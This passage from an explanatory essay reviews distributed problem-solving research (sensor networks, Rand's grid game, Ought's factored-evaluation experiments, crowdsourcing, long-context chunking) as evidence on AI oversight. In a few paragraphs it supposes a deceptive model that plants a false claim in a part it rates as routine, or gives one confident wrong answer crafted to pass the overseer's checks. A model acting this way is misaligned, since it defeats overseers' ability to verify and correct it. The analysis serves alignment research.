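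To repair this, the nodes have to exchange results in both directions. When A receives B's track, it can extend the track backwards and find that it fits the sounds from steps 1 to 3, provided that A's sensor missed the aircraft at steps 4 and 5. A then needs a new explanation for the sounds it detected from step 4 onwards. B, which covers part of the same area, can help confirm that most of those sounds were a ghost and that the aircraft is the source A was missing. B's result also improves, because its uncertain six-step track is now part of a ten-step one. The final map includes a position at step 4 that neither sensor recorded.

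A parent in Ought's tree could arrange the same exchange by sending B's track to A in a new question. But it would first have to suspect that part of A's ghost was an aircraft, and the only clue in the two reports is that B's aircraft has no origin.

FA/C nodes do this without a parent. Each node draws tentative conclusions from the data it has, sends some of them to other nodes and carries on without waiting for a reply. When a result arrives, the node uses it to rule out some possibilities, and may have to use one part of the result while rejecting another. It also has to keep competing explanations available in case later information favours one it had ranked low. The nodes deal with a faulty sensor the same way they deal with ordinary uncertainty. All this makes every program more complicated and requires it to do more computation than it would alone.

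### Three programs and one sentence

Lesser and Lee Erman, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, first tested the approach on speech. They ran three complete copies of Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program developed there. Each copy received one continuous stretch of a recorded utterance, and the copies could exchange only high-level guesses, such as possible phrases.

The three programs reached the same result as a single program with the whole recording. According to the 1981 paper, they transmitted only 44% of the high-level hypotheses they generated locally. Performance declined gradually when the channel lost up to half of the messages.

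The 1981 paper reports a speedup of 60%, but ten years later Lesser called it "slight". Either way, three programs were well short of three times as fast as one. Some shortfall was to be expected, because their stretches of the recording overlapped, so they processed some of the sound more than once.

Lesser and Erman used the overlap to ensure that at least one program had the complete sound of every word. A program with only part of a word would have had too many candidate words to consider, and the routine that compared words with the recording would have needed a redesign, because it couldn't distinguish missing sound from sound that didn't match. The design therefore guaranteed that some program could recognise each word, so the experiment tested whether programs could combine words and phrases.

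They could give that guarantee because words are short and their sounds come one after another. For a long report, the equivalent would be to guarantee that, for every fact that matters, some judge sees all the passages that bear on it. In the tutoring example, one judge would have to see both the test results and the sentence in the appendix about practice material, so someone would have to know that they belong together.

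### Distraction

The speech experiment also revealed a problem that Lesser calls distraction. If a program's part of the recording did little to rule out wrong interpretations, the program would quickly produce an incorrect phrase and send it to the others. Another program might then try to extend that phrase and neglect a correct one of its own.

This happened because each program treated the results it received the same way as its own. The same design made the network robust. No program had information about what the others would send, so a lost message didn't leave it waiting. But without that information, a program also couldn't detect when it was about to duplicate work or identify which of its results the others needed.

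Lesser illustrates the last point with two programs that rate the importance of their possible next steps. The first has steps rated 95 and 90, and the second has steps rated 95, 50 and 40. Each does its 95 first. The second program then chooses its 50 over its 40, which is a mistake, because the result of the first program's 90 would have lowered the 50 to 40 and raised the 40 to 60. The network would have done better if the first program had done its 90 before its 95, but nothing in that program's own ratings indicated this.

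The speech programs had used a single rating, but the group's later programs separately rated how likely a result was to be part of the final answer and how useful it would be to work on it. A node could then treat a neighbour's result as probably correct without dropping its own work to extend it.

The designers still had to decide how much weight a node should give to requests and results from other nodes. Too much weight makes the node easy to distract, and too little wastes useful information. A fixed discount works if one node's sensor is known to be worse than the others, but Lesser says that often nobody knows in advance whose information will be better. In their history of the laboratory, Lesser and Corkill credit this period's work with showing the benefit of "skeptical" agents.

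Language-model agents that read each other's work can distract one another in this way. The isolated workers in Ought's tree can't, but a wrong answer to a subquestion can still distract the parent that asked it. Suppose a parent can ask ten subquestions, and the answer to the second is plausible but wrong. If it spends the other eight following up that answer, it has none left to explore the right one. Distraction mostly just slowed the speech programs, because they could return to their own correct phrases later, but it can lead a worker with a fixed budget to a wrong answer.

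When nodes share tentative results, one node may stop looking for alternatives because it has received a convincing result from another. The sender then has to notify it if that result becomes doubtful, or the alternatives stay unexplored. The Amherst group built a mechanism for suppressing redundant work in this way, but tested it only in a single program, because they never wrote the code to lower confidence in a result that nothing could extend. A factored-cognition tree needs similar notifications if a worker's answer can influence several branches before anyone finds a mistake in it.

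### Traffic lights that adjust to each other

The group also studied traffic lights, which Smith and Davis had used as an example of a problem whose partial solutions don't need to be combined at the end. A node at each intersection chose its own timings and repeatedly refined them in response to its neighbours' choices. This worked well only when the nodes had a global ordering.

Refinement without an order can go wrong. Suppose the green lights at two intersections a block apart are badly timed, so cars leaving one always stop at the other. Each node shifts its timing by ten seconds to suit the other's current setting. Because both have shifted, the gap between their green lights is unchanged and the cars still stop. If only one node shifts its timing, the cars no longer have to stop.

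So a task can need some knowledge of the whole even when the final answer is just a collection of local settings. For traffic lights, a designer can supply this knowledge once, as an ordering, without inspecting every setting. An overseer would also benefit from global knowledge that takes this little work to supply, but it is much less obvious what that knowledge would be for an argument.

### A manager that couldn't join two tracks

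Each new experiment with Hearsay-II would have required major changes to the program. The Amherst group therefore built the Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed, a simulated network of programs that track vehicles by sound. The researchers could change the sensors' locations, range and accuracy. They could also change what kinds of knowledge each program had and which programs reported to which others.

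One set of experiments compared a lateral organisation, in which nodes cooperate as equals, with a hierarchical one. Lesser describes a hierarchy in which the lower nodes interpret their own data and send any highly rated result to a single top node. The top node combines these results, works out what is missing and sends requests to the lower nodes, which treat them as important.

The researchers expected the hierarchy to win because only its top node would have all the pieces of track. A single piece is uncertain and reveals little about the others, but several together can rule out most interpretations. However, the experiments produced no clear winner.

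Lesser's explanation is that the top node couldn't reason well enough to use the information it had. For example, no program in the testbed could join two tracks unless they shared at least one time step. The top node therefore couldn't join a track covering steps 3 to 5 with one covering steps 6 to 10, even if the speed, acceleration, position and vehicle type were all compatible with a single vehicle. It also had no good method for weighing competing explanations.

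Given two compatible tracks with a gap between them, a more capable top node could have inferred that both were more likely to be correct and worked out where the vehicle must have been in between. It could then have asked a lower node to look there. If there were two possible versions of the earlier track, the top node could have asked for the evidence that would best distinguish them.

Lesser offers this explanation after the fact, as one possibility. He says that a later architecture, RESUN, provides the missing reasoning, but he doesn't report repeating the comparison with it. Still, the programs did lack the ability to join tracks, and this would have hurt a node that depended on combining other nodes' results more than one that mostly interpreted its own.

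Of these experiments, this one comes closest to the situation of an overseer who has to combine results it couldn't have produced. The lower nodes didn't misreport their results, and the top node could receive all the information it needed for a better answer. More accurate tracks wouldn't have solved the problem, because the top node lacked the knowledge to combine them. An overseer can likewise judge every leaf question correctly and still not see what the answers imply together.

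A weak overseer could also check the joining of tracks with help. An assistant could propose which tracks to connect, and the overseer could check whether a vehicle at that speed could have travelled from the end of one to the start of the other, even if the overseer would never have thought of connecting them. But an assistant that isn't trying to help can leave out an inconvenient connection, and checking the ones it does propose won't reveal the omission.

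### A committee of nine and a hierarchy of thirteen

Rand's comparison had a clearer result. *Network Structures for Distributed Situation Assessment* (Wesson, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) studied how to organise a military network of sensors, at first using people as the nodes. Rand staff sat at computer terminals and played a game in which they tried to identify, as early as possible, words and phrases moving across a grid of 15 by 15 squares.

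Nine players each saw an area of about six by six squares on a grid of letters. The areas overlapped, some letters were wrong, and no area was large enough to show a complete phrase. Players could send only a limited number of messages. In the committee, each of the nine could write to any of the others. The hierarchy had the same nine positions plus three middle managers and one person at the top, none of whom could see the grid. Its members could write only to the level directly above or below them, so two neighbours who each saw half of a word had to go through a manager.

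Each organisation had one practice session and two that counted. Because every session used a different puzzle, Wesson and colleagues compared the players with an imaginary node that saw the whole grid without errors and followed fixed rules for when to report a word. The committee came closer to this benchmark than the hierarchy did in every session that counted.

| | Committee | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
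| People | 9 | 13 |
| Phrases identified | 83% | 62% |
| Average delay in reporting a phrase, compared with the benchmark | 1.2 rounds | 2.6 rounds |
| Average time to answer a message | About 1 minute | 3 to 4 minutes |
| Repeated messages | 7 | 21 |

People in the hierarchy also sent about twice as many messages per puzzle. Many of these relayed information that neighbours in the committee could have exchanged directly, and others asked whether someone was busy. A middle manager who didn't know the answer to a question had to ask someone else, wait for a reply and remember who had originally asked. This left the managers little time to look for phrases, and the person at the top received too little information to be of much use.

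Each organisation had only two scored sessions, so differences between the puzzles or the players could account for some of the gap. Wesson and colleagues call the trials informal and don't conclude that committees are better in general. They think their hierarchy would have done much better if the people at the bottom could have talked to each other and the managers could have sent more messages.

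Their explanation for the overload is that a new level of management helps only if the reports it receives are simpler than the data below, or if the managers have extra resources to handle them. In this game the reports weren't much simpler, because identifying a word often depended on individual letters. An overseer who receives one-line answers to leaf questions can read them easily, but the answers may have lost the detail needed to combine them, and asking for that detail brings the overload back.

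A parent in Ought's tree also has to relay details between siblings, and Rand's managers show how much work this can be when the parent doesn't know in advance which details matter. Some of the managers' difficulty arose because the words moved, which could make an answer out of date before it arrived. A document under review doesn't change, so relaying a detail slowly delays the answer without making it less accurate.

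Wesson and colleagues also warn that, although rules for what to report reduce the number of messages, a badly chosen rule can filter out critical information "with nobody being aware of any difficulties".

The group then had programs play a simpler version of the game on a nine-by-nine grid. They compared a single program that saw everything with two networks of nine programs, one whose programs could communicate and one whose programs couldn't. All three setups made about the same number of correct reports. The single program took three to ten times as long as the slowest program in the networks, but it made significantly fewer wrong and repeated reports.

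To the researchers' surprise, communication made little difference apart from reducing repeated reports. The first program to see a word could usually identify it alone, so the others had little to add. The benefit of communication seems to depend on how much the pieces depend on each other, which in this version was very little. The group didn't test a hierarchy of programs, partly because the human hierarchy had done so badly and partly because they lacked the computing resources and time.

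### Nodes that exchange their plans

Both groups looked for ways to coordinate nodes without sending too many messages. Wesson and colleagues proposed, but didn't build, a system in which each node keeps a model of what its neighbours expect and sends a message only when something surprising happens. The Amherst group built a system based on a related idea, partial global planning, in which the nodes send each other their plans.

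In this scheme, a node first does a quick, simplified analysis of its data to predict its likely results. It uses these predictions to make a plan listing its main goals, their order, how long each will take and how good the result should be. The node sends this plan to others and looks for connections between their goals and its own. If two nodes are both following the same vehicle, for example, they can agree on which one will cover the overlapping area. A node can also do work sooner if it would help a neighbour, as the program with the steps rated 95 and 90 needed to do.

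The nodes don't try to find the best possible plan. They ignore small delays, because recomputing everything would take more effort than it saved, and they may briefly follow inconsistent plans. This is acceptable in vehicle tracking, where poor coordination only delays the answer.

Lesser reports that partial global planning made the nodes' activity much more coherent, though he gives no figure for the improvement. Lesser and Corkill describe it as the first demonstration that planning among several agents could solve complex coordination problems in a realistic amount of computing time. The experiments also showed an advantage in organising the nodes one way to coordinate the work and another way to do it, which became important as networks grew. With thirteen nodes, it was already impractical for all of them to exchange plans, so a few top-level nodes had to plan for the rest, which could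 still share the work under a different organisation.

If the nodes' goals have little to do with each other, the time spent planning how to coordinate is mostly wasted. The scheme also assumes that nodes can predict their own work with some accuracy, estimate how long it will take, and generally stick to the order they announced.

When an honest node makes a bad prediction, it causes a delay and the other nodes adjust. Assuming honesty is riskier for an overseer who relies on a model's own account of its work. Suppose a model rates 19 parts of an analysis as uncertain and one as routine, and the overseer has time to check only ten parts and picks them from the uncertain ones. The model can then put a false claim in the routine part, where nobody will check it. Choosing some of the ten at random would give every part a chance of being checked, but some checks would go to parts that really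 are routine.

Partial global planning also gives lower priority to goals unrelated to any other node's goals, on the assumption that they are less likely to be correct. This makes sense for tracking vehicles, since a real vehicle usually leaves traces in more than one region and a burst of noise often doesn't. It would be a bad rule for reviewing a report, where an isolated remark like the one in the tutoring appendix can matter most.

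### Why honest mistakes are easier to correct

FA/C systems reached the correct answer a high percentage of the time, even though the nodes exchanged little of their data. Lesser and Corkill attribute this to near-monotonicity, the tendency of well-supported conclusions to survive further evidence. In his 1991 article, Lesser gave a more detailed list of what he thought the approach needs:

- Most partial solutions that nodes produce alone are correct, or at least there are enough correct ones to get the network started.
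- The pieces constrain each other strongly enough for nodes to detect common mistakes before those mistakes spread widely.
- The order in which information arrives doesn't matter too much, and nodes can quickly discard most wrong lines of work or recognise them as doubtful.

He calls these qualitative intuitions and asks whether a theory could quantify them. They concern mistakes that nodes make because their data are noisy or incomplete. Such mistakes tend to be detectable, because nothing adjusts a sensor's errors to fit its neighbours' readings. A ghost track, for example, has no source, or it stops at a boundary where a real aircraft would have continued.

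A deceptive model could answer nearly every subquestion correctly and give a false answer only to the one on which the conclusion depends. If it knew which comparisons the overseer would make, it could choose a false answer that passed all of them. It could also attach a high confidence to that answer, whereas an honest node with poor data would usually report a low one. The success of functionally accurate, cooperative (FA/C) networks is therefore weak evidence that an overseer could combine a deceptive model's answers safely.

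The failures carry over to AI oversight better than the successes do. Programs distracted each other, middle managers became overloaded, and the testbed's top node couldn't join tracks that belonged together, even though none of the programs was deceptive. An overseer could run into any of these problems with a helpful, honest model.

The researchers could also diagnose these failures because they could check the results against the vehicles they had placed in the testbed and, at Rand, against the whole puzzle. An overseer who fails to join two tracks sees two vehicles and no sign of an error. To find such gaps in an overseer's reasoning, researchers would have to test the overseer on problems whose answers they already know.

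## Experiments with people as the workers

Tracking vehicles and spotting words on a grid are narrow tasks. People can attempt almost any question, so experiments with them better test whether difficult thinking in general can be split into small pieces. Ought ran such experiments from 2018 until the end of 2019. By then, crowdsourcing researchers, who pay strangers on the internet to do small jobs, had spent several years on the same problem, mostly to get good work from cheap labour.

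### Reading questions, 90 seconds at a time

By July 2018, Ought (2018) had run only informal trials in which one person worked through a whole question tree. It planned to bring in about five people, with a human manager handing out the questions. Managing was harder than Ought expected, so it had a program assign the questions instead. The program kept two people from working on the same question at once and made sure subquestions had answers before anyone returned to the question above them. Assigning questions to people is the allocation step, which Durfee thinks researchers neglect.

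In November and December of that year, Ought held seven one-hour sessions online, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organisations. Participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college admission test, in all but one session. They worked under time limits, generally 90 seconds per workspace, in every session except the last.

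Stuhlmüller says that the participants in Ought's early experiments knew the research background, which made them about as favourable a group as one could hope for, but they solved only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person five to ten minutes took at least one to two hours when split into a tree of subquestions, and the sessions lasted only an hour. Ought thought the groups could have solved many or all of the questions with more time. Its overall impression was that factored cognition is "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", though it suspected that the sessions hadn't reached the hardest part.

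It's hard to tell which step failed because the groups mostly ran out of time. The rush itself caused some of the trouble, and Ought came to prefer limiting how much a worker can read and write, for example to 400 characters, over limiting the worker's time. Participants also lacked shared rules, for example on whether someone with time left in a budget should use it or return it.

Ought added "oracles" to make trees finish sooner. These are participants with unlimited time and all the background information, who directly answer the subquestions that seem least informative. This saves a lot of labour, but an oracle's answer may draw on context that no isolated worker would have had, so a tree that succeeds with oracles is weaker evidence than one that succeeds without them.

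### Ten minutes per programmer

In the same period Ought tried a looser arrangement called Relay. The tasks came from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. One puzzle is to find the smallest cube number whose digits you can rearrange into exactly five cubes, counting the number itself. Each participant had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left the work and some notes to the next person. Participants didn't have to build a tree, because Ought wanted to see how people would split a problem if left to themselves.

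Ninety-eight people signed up. They made 281 attempts on 40 problems and solved four.

Ought gave several reasons for the low number. Participants tended to push for a solution in their own ten minutes when leaving the work in better order for the next person would have helped more, and they needed several attempts to learn this. They couldn't be confident that the code strangers had left them was correct, and it sometimes contained bugs. Skill also varied so much that some participants couldn't have solved the problems even with unlimited time, which makes it hard to blame the low number on splitting up the work. A few habits seemed to help, such as restating the problem more simply, writing tests for the parts and keeping a list of tasks.

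The attempts add up to about 47 hours, or 70 minutes per problem, and some of the problems would take a single programmer longer. There was no comparison group of people who each had 70 minutes alone, so the 36 unsolved problems are weak evidence of how much the handovers hurt performance.

The four solved problems may also be weak evidence that splitting the work helped. One participant later told John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, that the shared document had been mostly useless. People spent their turn catching up and often repeated earlier work, until somebody ignored the notes and solved the whole problem in one turn. Supposedly it was usually the same person. If that was typical, the successes came from a programmer who didn't need the others, and the group never combined its partial results.

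### Judges who can't read the review

In March 2019, Ought switched to factored evaluation and moved to a larger pool of paid participants. By October, more than 60 people were working a combined 150-plus hours a week.

In Ought's new experiments, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for Pitchfork, a music magazine, thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, roughly a hundred words, and so never saw the whole review. Two experts had read it and gave different answers. One was honest and the other tried to get a plausible wrong answer accepted, but neither could misquote the text. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Both experts answered each question, and a different judge, who could ask further questions, had to decide which answer was the honest one.

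Contests multiply quickly under these rules. If every judge used all six questions, three levels of questioning would require 258 further contests. In the most extreme case that Ought describes, 22 participants completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions over more than two months, and the judge at the top still hadn't chosen an answer. So trees for checking answers grew too large, as trees for producing them had.

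Ought's remedy was a version closer to debate. The two experts agree to dispute a single path down the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else.

Ought published no success rate for these contests, and wrote that it hadn't yet shown that factored evaluation works reliably. It found splitting questions the hardest part. It had hoped that people who played the game often enough would discover good ways to do this, but most of the methods they found worked only for this game and for music reviews. Ought's own staff found splitting difficult too. In one strategy, the judge asked the experts how to choose between them and then followed that procedure. In another, the experts wrote out a complete argument for each answer in advance, so the judges only had to check the arguments.

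### Forty-nine arguments about films

Ought's last experiment of this kind, reported in January 2020, also used an argument written in advance. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that the expert was at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The rest followed the pattern of the tutoring example, including a second expert who added contrary quotations. Ebert's reviews are about 5,000 characters long, but someone judging a subclaim saw at most 200 characters of supporting quotations and 200 of contrary ones. Someone judging the main claim saw at most 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of contrary quotations.

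At least four people judged each step. To compare, Ought also showed some participants only the claim, and others the claim with quotations but no subclaims. It collected 2,722 judgements altogether, and these were the best results it could get in each condition while keeping at least 80% of accepted claims true:

| What the judges had | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
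| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| The full tree, one step each | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been 51% accurate. The full trees did better, but Ought says the results don't show whether they did better than plain quotations.

The 69% accuracy also depends heavily on how the judgements are combined. For each step, Ought chose which of the judges' estimates to use (the lowest, the middle one or something in between) and how high it had to be for the step to pass. In the best setting, Ought used an estimate close to the lowest and required it to be above 23%. A full tree collected about 32 estimates on average, so a single sceptical judge could make the whole tree fail. When Ought used the middle estimate and required it to be above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%.

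This makes some sense because judges tended to believe the claims, including most of the false ones. The useful estimate was therefore often the unusually low one, which a majority vote would have ignored. But one mistaken sceptic can reject a true claim, and adding judges makes this more likely.

But Ought admits that it picked the settings after seeing the data. Picking settings this way can make judges look more reliable than they are. The judges in the first row of the table had no evidence and did no better than chance as a group, yet with a well-chosen setting, every claim they accepted was true. Ought's employees also wrote the claims and chose ones that would suit a small tree, so other claims might well be harder.

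### What the judges missed

To study the mistakes, Ought used a more ordinary setting, in which a step passed if about three quarters of its estimates were above 50%. This setting accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

For eight of the nine false claims, judges failed to notice that a piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad that a film's political statement was spreading around the world although China had banned the film. The four subclaims were, roughly, that the reviewer stressed the film's view of Chinese history, stressed its criticism of communism, described the political reaction to it, and expressed excitement that it was spreading despite the ban. The judges accepted the claim, but the reviewer was excited that the film's *artistic* treatment of history was spreading, which was consistent with all four subclaims.

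This is a more worrying failure of synthesis than the tutoring example, because the gap was on the screen in front of the judges, while the fact that undermined the tutoring conclusion was hidden in an appendix. The second expert couldn't point out the gap either, because the rules allowed only quotations, and there was no passage to quote stating that the four statements together didn't establish the fifth. Ought proposed letting the second expert make claims as well, but hadn't tried it.

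Other mistakes came from the limit on context. Two quotations were used to support a claim that a film was about high-school activists. They called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Someone who read the whole review could tell, because one character had graduated from college, but the clues were scattered through the text and no 200-character quotation captured them.

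The same limit worked against true claims. One review praised a film by describing its heroine's small indignities at length, from a foul-smelling truck to a stranger who spoils the plot of her novel. The paragraph as a whole is clearly favourable, but no single sentence is strong evidence of the film's quality. For six of the twelve rejected claims, Ought blamed evidence that was too ambiguous or indirect for a small tree. Mistakes by the experts, such as badly defined claims, contributed substantially to eight of the rejections.

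Ought expected larger trees to help, and hoped that trees of depth five would eventually work for a wide range of claims. Larger trees would have room for more evidence but would need far more accurate judges. The trees in the experiment had about three subclaims each, and so about four steps. A tree of depth five with three subclaims under every claim has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 steps, and under the weakest-link rule a true claim passes only if every step does. If each valid step had an independent 1% chance of being wrongly rejected, about 4% of true claims would fail with a four-step tree and about 70% with a 121-step tree. A more forgiving rule would reject fewer true claims but let more false ones through.

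Ought did not go on to build the deeper trees with human judges. It ended its factored-evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and turned to Elicit, a tool that at first helped people make forecasts.

### Crowd workers with somebody else's plan

Crowdsourcing research is more encouraging about what strangers can do when each handles a small part of a task. Most of this research used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for tasks that pay a few cents each.

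Soylent, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues presented in 2010, put crowd workers inside a word processor. It used a pattern called find-fix-verify. To shorten a paragraph, some workers marked passages that could be shorter, others rewrote a marked passage, and a third group voted out bad rewrites. A student's *Reflection on “Soylent”*, from a course at Virginia Tech, reports that the system cut texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, that its proofreading was 67% accurate, and that workers understood what users wanted in 88% of custom requests.

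Synthesis is trivial here, because each corrected passage goes back where it came from. The first step is the weak point, because if no worker marks an error, nobody rewrites the passage and the voters never see it. An overseer has the same weakness if their assistants look for flaws in a report and pass on only what they find.

In *CrowdForge*, Kittur, Smus and colleagues (2011) took on larger jobs, such as writing an encyclopedia article. Their system has workers split the job (partition), do the pieces (map) and merge the results (reduce). For an article, one worker writes an outline, others collect facts for each heading, and others turn the facts into paragraphs. The workers never spoke to each other, but their articles compared favourably with those by single authors and with Simple English Wikipedia entries. The workers' articles also varied less in quality than the single authors'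 did.

An encyclopedia article suits this approach because a section on a city's history puts few constraints on the section about its transport. A bad outline can still spoil everything based on it, so the designers could add tasks in which workers check each other's output or vote on the best version. Boris Smus, who wrote the software, cites an older example, CastingWords, a company that had long recordings transcribed in overlapping segments. Lesser and Erman's speech programs had worked on overlapping stretches of sound for much the same reason.

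### When the workers have to plan

In both systems, a researcher who understood the task designed the split. Turkomatic (Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann, 2012) left the splitting to crowd workers, which makes it the closest of these systems to Ought's tree. A worker decides whether a task is small enough to do for the price offered. If it isn't, the worker divides it and the pieces go to other workers, who face the same choice. Someone later merges the solutions.

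In two evaluations, Kulkarni and colleagues found that letting the crowd plan without supervision was "partially successful". Quality improved substantially when the person who had requested the work watched the plan develop and stepped in to change tasks or ask for new solutions. A summary of the study on 1Cademy (2021), a site that collects study notes, also attributes the better results to more knowledgeable workers. So the crowd's planning fell short, and it improved with help from someone who could see the whole job. An overseer who splits a job because it is too big to see whole can't give that help.

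People may also plan badly because, as Heath and Staudenmayer argue in *Coordination Neglect*, those who organise work pay more attention to dividing it than to integrating the pieces afterwards. Ought's film claims had a version of this problem. Each subclaim looked reasonable, but nobody had made sure that together they supported the conclusion.

Daniela Retelny, Michael Bernstein and Melissa Valentine went further in 2017, arguing that complex work needs plans that change as people learn more about the problem, and that a workflow fixed in advance gets in the way. In a talk that year, Bernstein (2017) gave examples of where the limit seemed to lie. Teams following a computer-run plan could improve an interface or build a quick prototype, but they could not design a product or engineer finished software. His group had not found a process structured enough for a computer to help with and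 still loose enough for open-ended goals.

The objection applies only partly to Ought's tree, because a worker there reads each answer before deciding what to ask next. It still applies to discoveries made far down the tree. A worker six levels below the top may find that the original question rests on a false assumption, but can tell only the worker directly above. Five people must then each recognise that it matters and pass it on, with only a few minutes and without seeing the original question.

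### The case against building on this

In 2022 Wentworth argued that these results should have surprised nobody, and that splitting problems is a poor foundation for AI alignment. He labelled the piece a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He called the tree of human-like assistants an infinite bureaucracy, and pointed out that ordinary bureaucracies work badly even though most people in them want to help. Companies would earn a great deal by combining different people's knowledge, such as a lawyer's knowledge of contracts and a business owner's knowledge of the deal. They have tried for centuries, but he would still expect a better contract from an owner who also knows the law than from an owner and a lawyer working together.

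Wentworth accepts that some problems split well, and gives production lines and competitive markets as examples. But he argues that alignment contains many subproblems, and that a strategy that relies on splitting all of them fails if even one can't be split without losing something crucial. An engineer who agreed with him described hardware teams of ten people who had to explain things to each other constantly, because the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes a different algorithm. The engineer thought a hundred people with a tenth of the time each would have made no progress.

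Wentworth also described how a very large tree might go wrong without any dishonest workers. A worker far down might ignore the question and reply, with a persuasive argument, that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Workers higher up have to choose which messages to pass on, and they will tend to choose the persuasive ones, which adds a selection process to the distraction Lesser described. In a larger tree there are more such messages to choose from, so the one that reaches the top will be more persuasive, whether or not it is true.

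### Which replies hold up

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, replied that the inefficiencies economists find in organisations come largely from people having different interests, which copies of one model might not have. Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about 20 people who shared a goal and still had many coordination problems. The experiments support Wentworth. Ought's first volunteers wanted the trees to succeed, and the relay programmers had nothing to gain from each other's failure. Shared goals would remove one source of trouble, but both groups had many others.

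Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the comparison because of the difference in size. If each assistant can ask two subquestions and training adds a hundred levels, the result approximates a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, far more than any organisation has had, and it could use methods that no small group can. Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone ran it. He guessed that splitting the work on the puzzle about cubes into ten-minute turns would make it take more than fifty times as long, or over 1,500 turns. Ought's relays averaged seven turns per problem.

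That is a good reason not to treat the relay or the one-hour reading sessions as a refutation, but it isn't evidence that large trees work. Wentworth answered that bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and that someone who expects the trend to reverse at enormous sizes needs a reason. The film experiment used trees of only one and two levels, so it can't settle this, although the arithmetic of 121 steps suggests that size brings its own problems. Discounting failures because the trees were small would also mean giving little weight to a success with small trees.

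A related reply is that models can carry out far more steps than volunteers. This would have helped in the reading sessions and the two-month tree, where labour ran out. It would have helped less with the film claims. Each of those trees had about 32 judgements, and the usual problem was that most judges overlooked the same gap, which more judgements from the same kind of judge wouldn't fix.

Shah's other point, which has better support, is that a careful method for splitting problems takes a lot of effort to work out, and a human organisation has to teach it to every member, whereas copies of a model need to learn it only once. This fits the crowd studies well, since strangers did good work in CrowdForge, where an expert had designed the procedure, but struggled in Turkomatic, where they had to devise their own. Ought likewise concluded that it needed stable teams and strategies developed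 by people who concentrated on the problem. But the successful procedures were for tasks whose structure the designer already understood, such as writing an encyclopedia article, and none of this work produced a procedure for questions in general.

The remaining reply is that an overseer only has to check answers. If so, Wentworth's one unsplittable subproblem matters less, because a single capable model can solve it whole as long as the overseer can split the checking. None of these experiments had people both produce and check answers to the same questions, so they don't measure how much easier checking is. The film trees show that isolated judges can sometimes catch a false claim that someone has argued for in earnest. At the best setting, the judges rejected 24 of the 25 false claims, but they also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones, and that setting was chosen using the correct answers.

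## Experiments with language models that split and recombine tasks

When one of Ought's trees gave a wrong answer, it was often unclear whether the workers had split the question badly, misjudged a piece or combined good answers badly. This is easier to find out with language models, because researchers can run the same task hundreds of times, change only one phase, and compare the results with known answers.

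### Three places to lose accuracy

A common reason to split a task between language models is that the text is too long for one model to read reliably. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, studied this case. A program cuts the text into chunks, a worker model processes each chunk without seeing the others, and a manager model combines what the workers return. Xu and colleagues divide the final score by the score of a perfect answer, call the ratio fidelity, and write it as a product:

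fidelity = task × aggregator × model

- The task factor is the score that the best possible manager would get from perfect worker outputs, divided by a perfect score. It falls below 1 when the outputs, in the form the design allows, leave out something the answer depends on.
- The aggregator factor is the score that the actual manager would get from perfect worker outputs, divided by the score that the best possible manager would get from them.
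- The model factor is the score that the actual manager gets from the workers' actual outputs, divided by the score it would get from perfect ones.

Suppose the task is to answer questions about a long contract, and a perfect score is 100. With perfect notes on every chunk, the best possible manager would score 90, because a few answers depend on how clauses in different chunks interact, which the notes don't record. The actual manager would score 72 with the same notes and 54 with the notes the workers actually write. The factors are therefore 0.9 (90/100), 0.8 (72/90) and 0.75 (54/72), and their product is 0.54. Perfect workers would raise the score only to 72, so an overseer who checked and corrected every note would recover less than half of the lost points.

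The formula is true by definition, because the intermediate scores cancel. It is useful only if someone can estimate those scores. Xu and colleagues varied the chunk size and the instructions to the models, and inferred from the final scores which kind of loss was largest, without measuring the three factors directly.

They used six tasks with texts of 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and models from 2024. These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta:

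| Task | Whole text at once | Best chunk size |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the value stored under a key | 15% | 100% |
| Find a number by rank, such as the second smallest | 9% | 57% |
| Answer open questions about a text | 56 | 63 |
| Answer multiple-choice questions about a text | 23% | 46% |
| Summarise a book | 19 | 28 |
| Name a character whose name is missing from a script | 18% | 17% |

The percentages are accuracy, and the other scores measure overlap with a reference answer. The right-hand column slightly overstates how well splitting works, since it shows the best of seven chunk sizes. On four of the six tasks, Llama did worse with the smallest chunks (1,000 tokens) than with the whole text.

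Splitting sometimes let a weaker model beat a stronger one. OpenAI's GPT-4o found the right number 33% of the time when it read the whole list. Working in chunks, Llama found it 57% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o mini 55%. GPT-4o already scored 100% on the lookup task, so splitting could not improve on it. Xu and colleagues report that chunking matched or beat the best single model on every task except the missing-character task.

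Clues to a character's identity are scattered through the script, in how other people talk to them. Llama's accuracy rose from 4% with the smallest chunks to 17% with chunks of 64,000 tokens. But it was only 18% with the whole script, so the task was mostly too hard for Llama whether or not the script was split. Overlapping neighbouring chunks by 1,000 tokens, as Lesser and Erman's speech programs did with sound, didn't help. An overlap can preserve a word that would otherwise be cut in half, but it's too short to bring together clues that are a hundred pages apart.

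Newer models should need less help from splitting. Xu and colleagues argue that splitting must eventually do better than a single model as texts get longer, but they assume that the single model's losses grow faster than in proportion to the length of the text. The length at which splitting starts to do better depends on the model, and GPT-4o's performance on the lookup task did not decline at all up to 128,000 tokens.

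### The second smallest number

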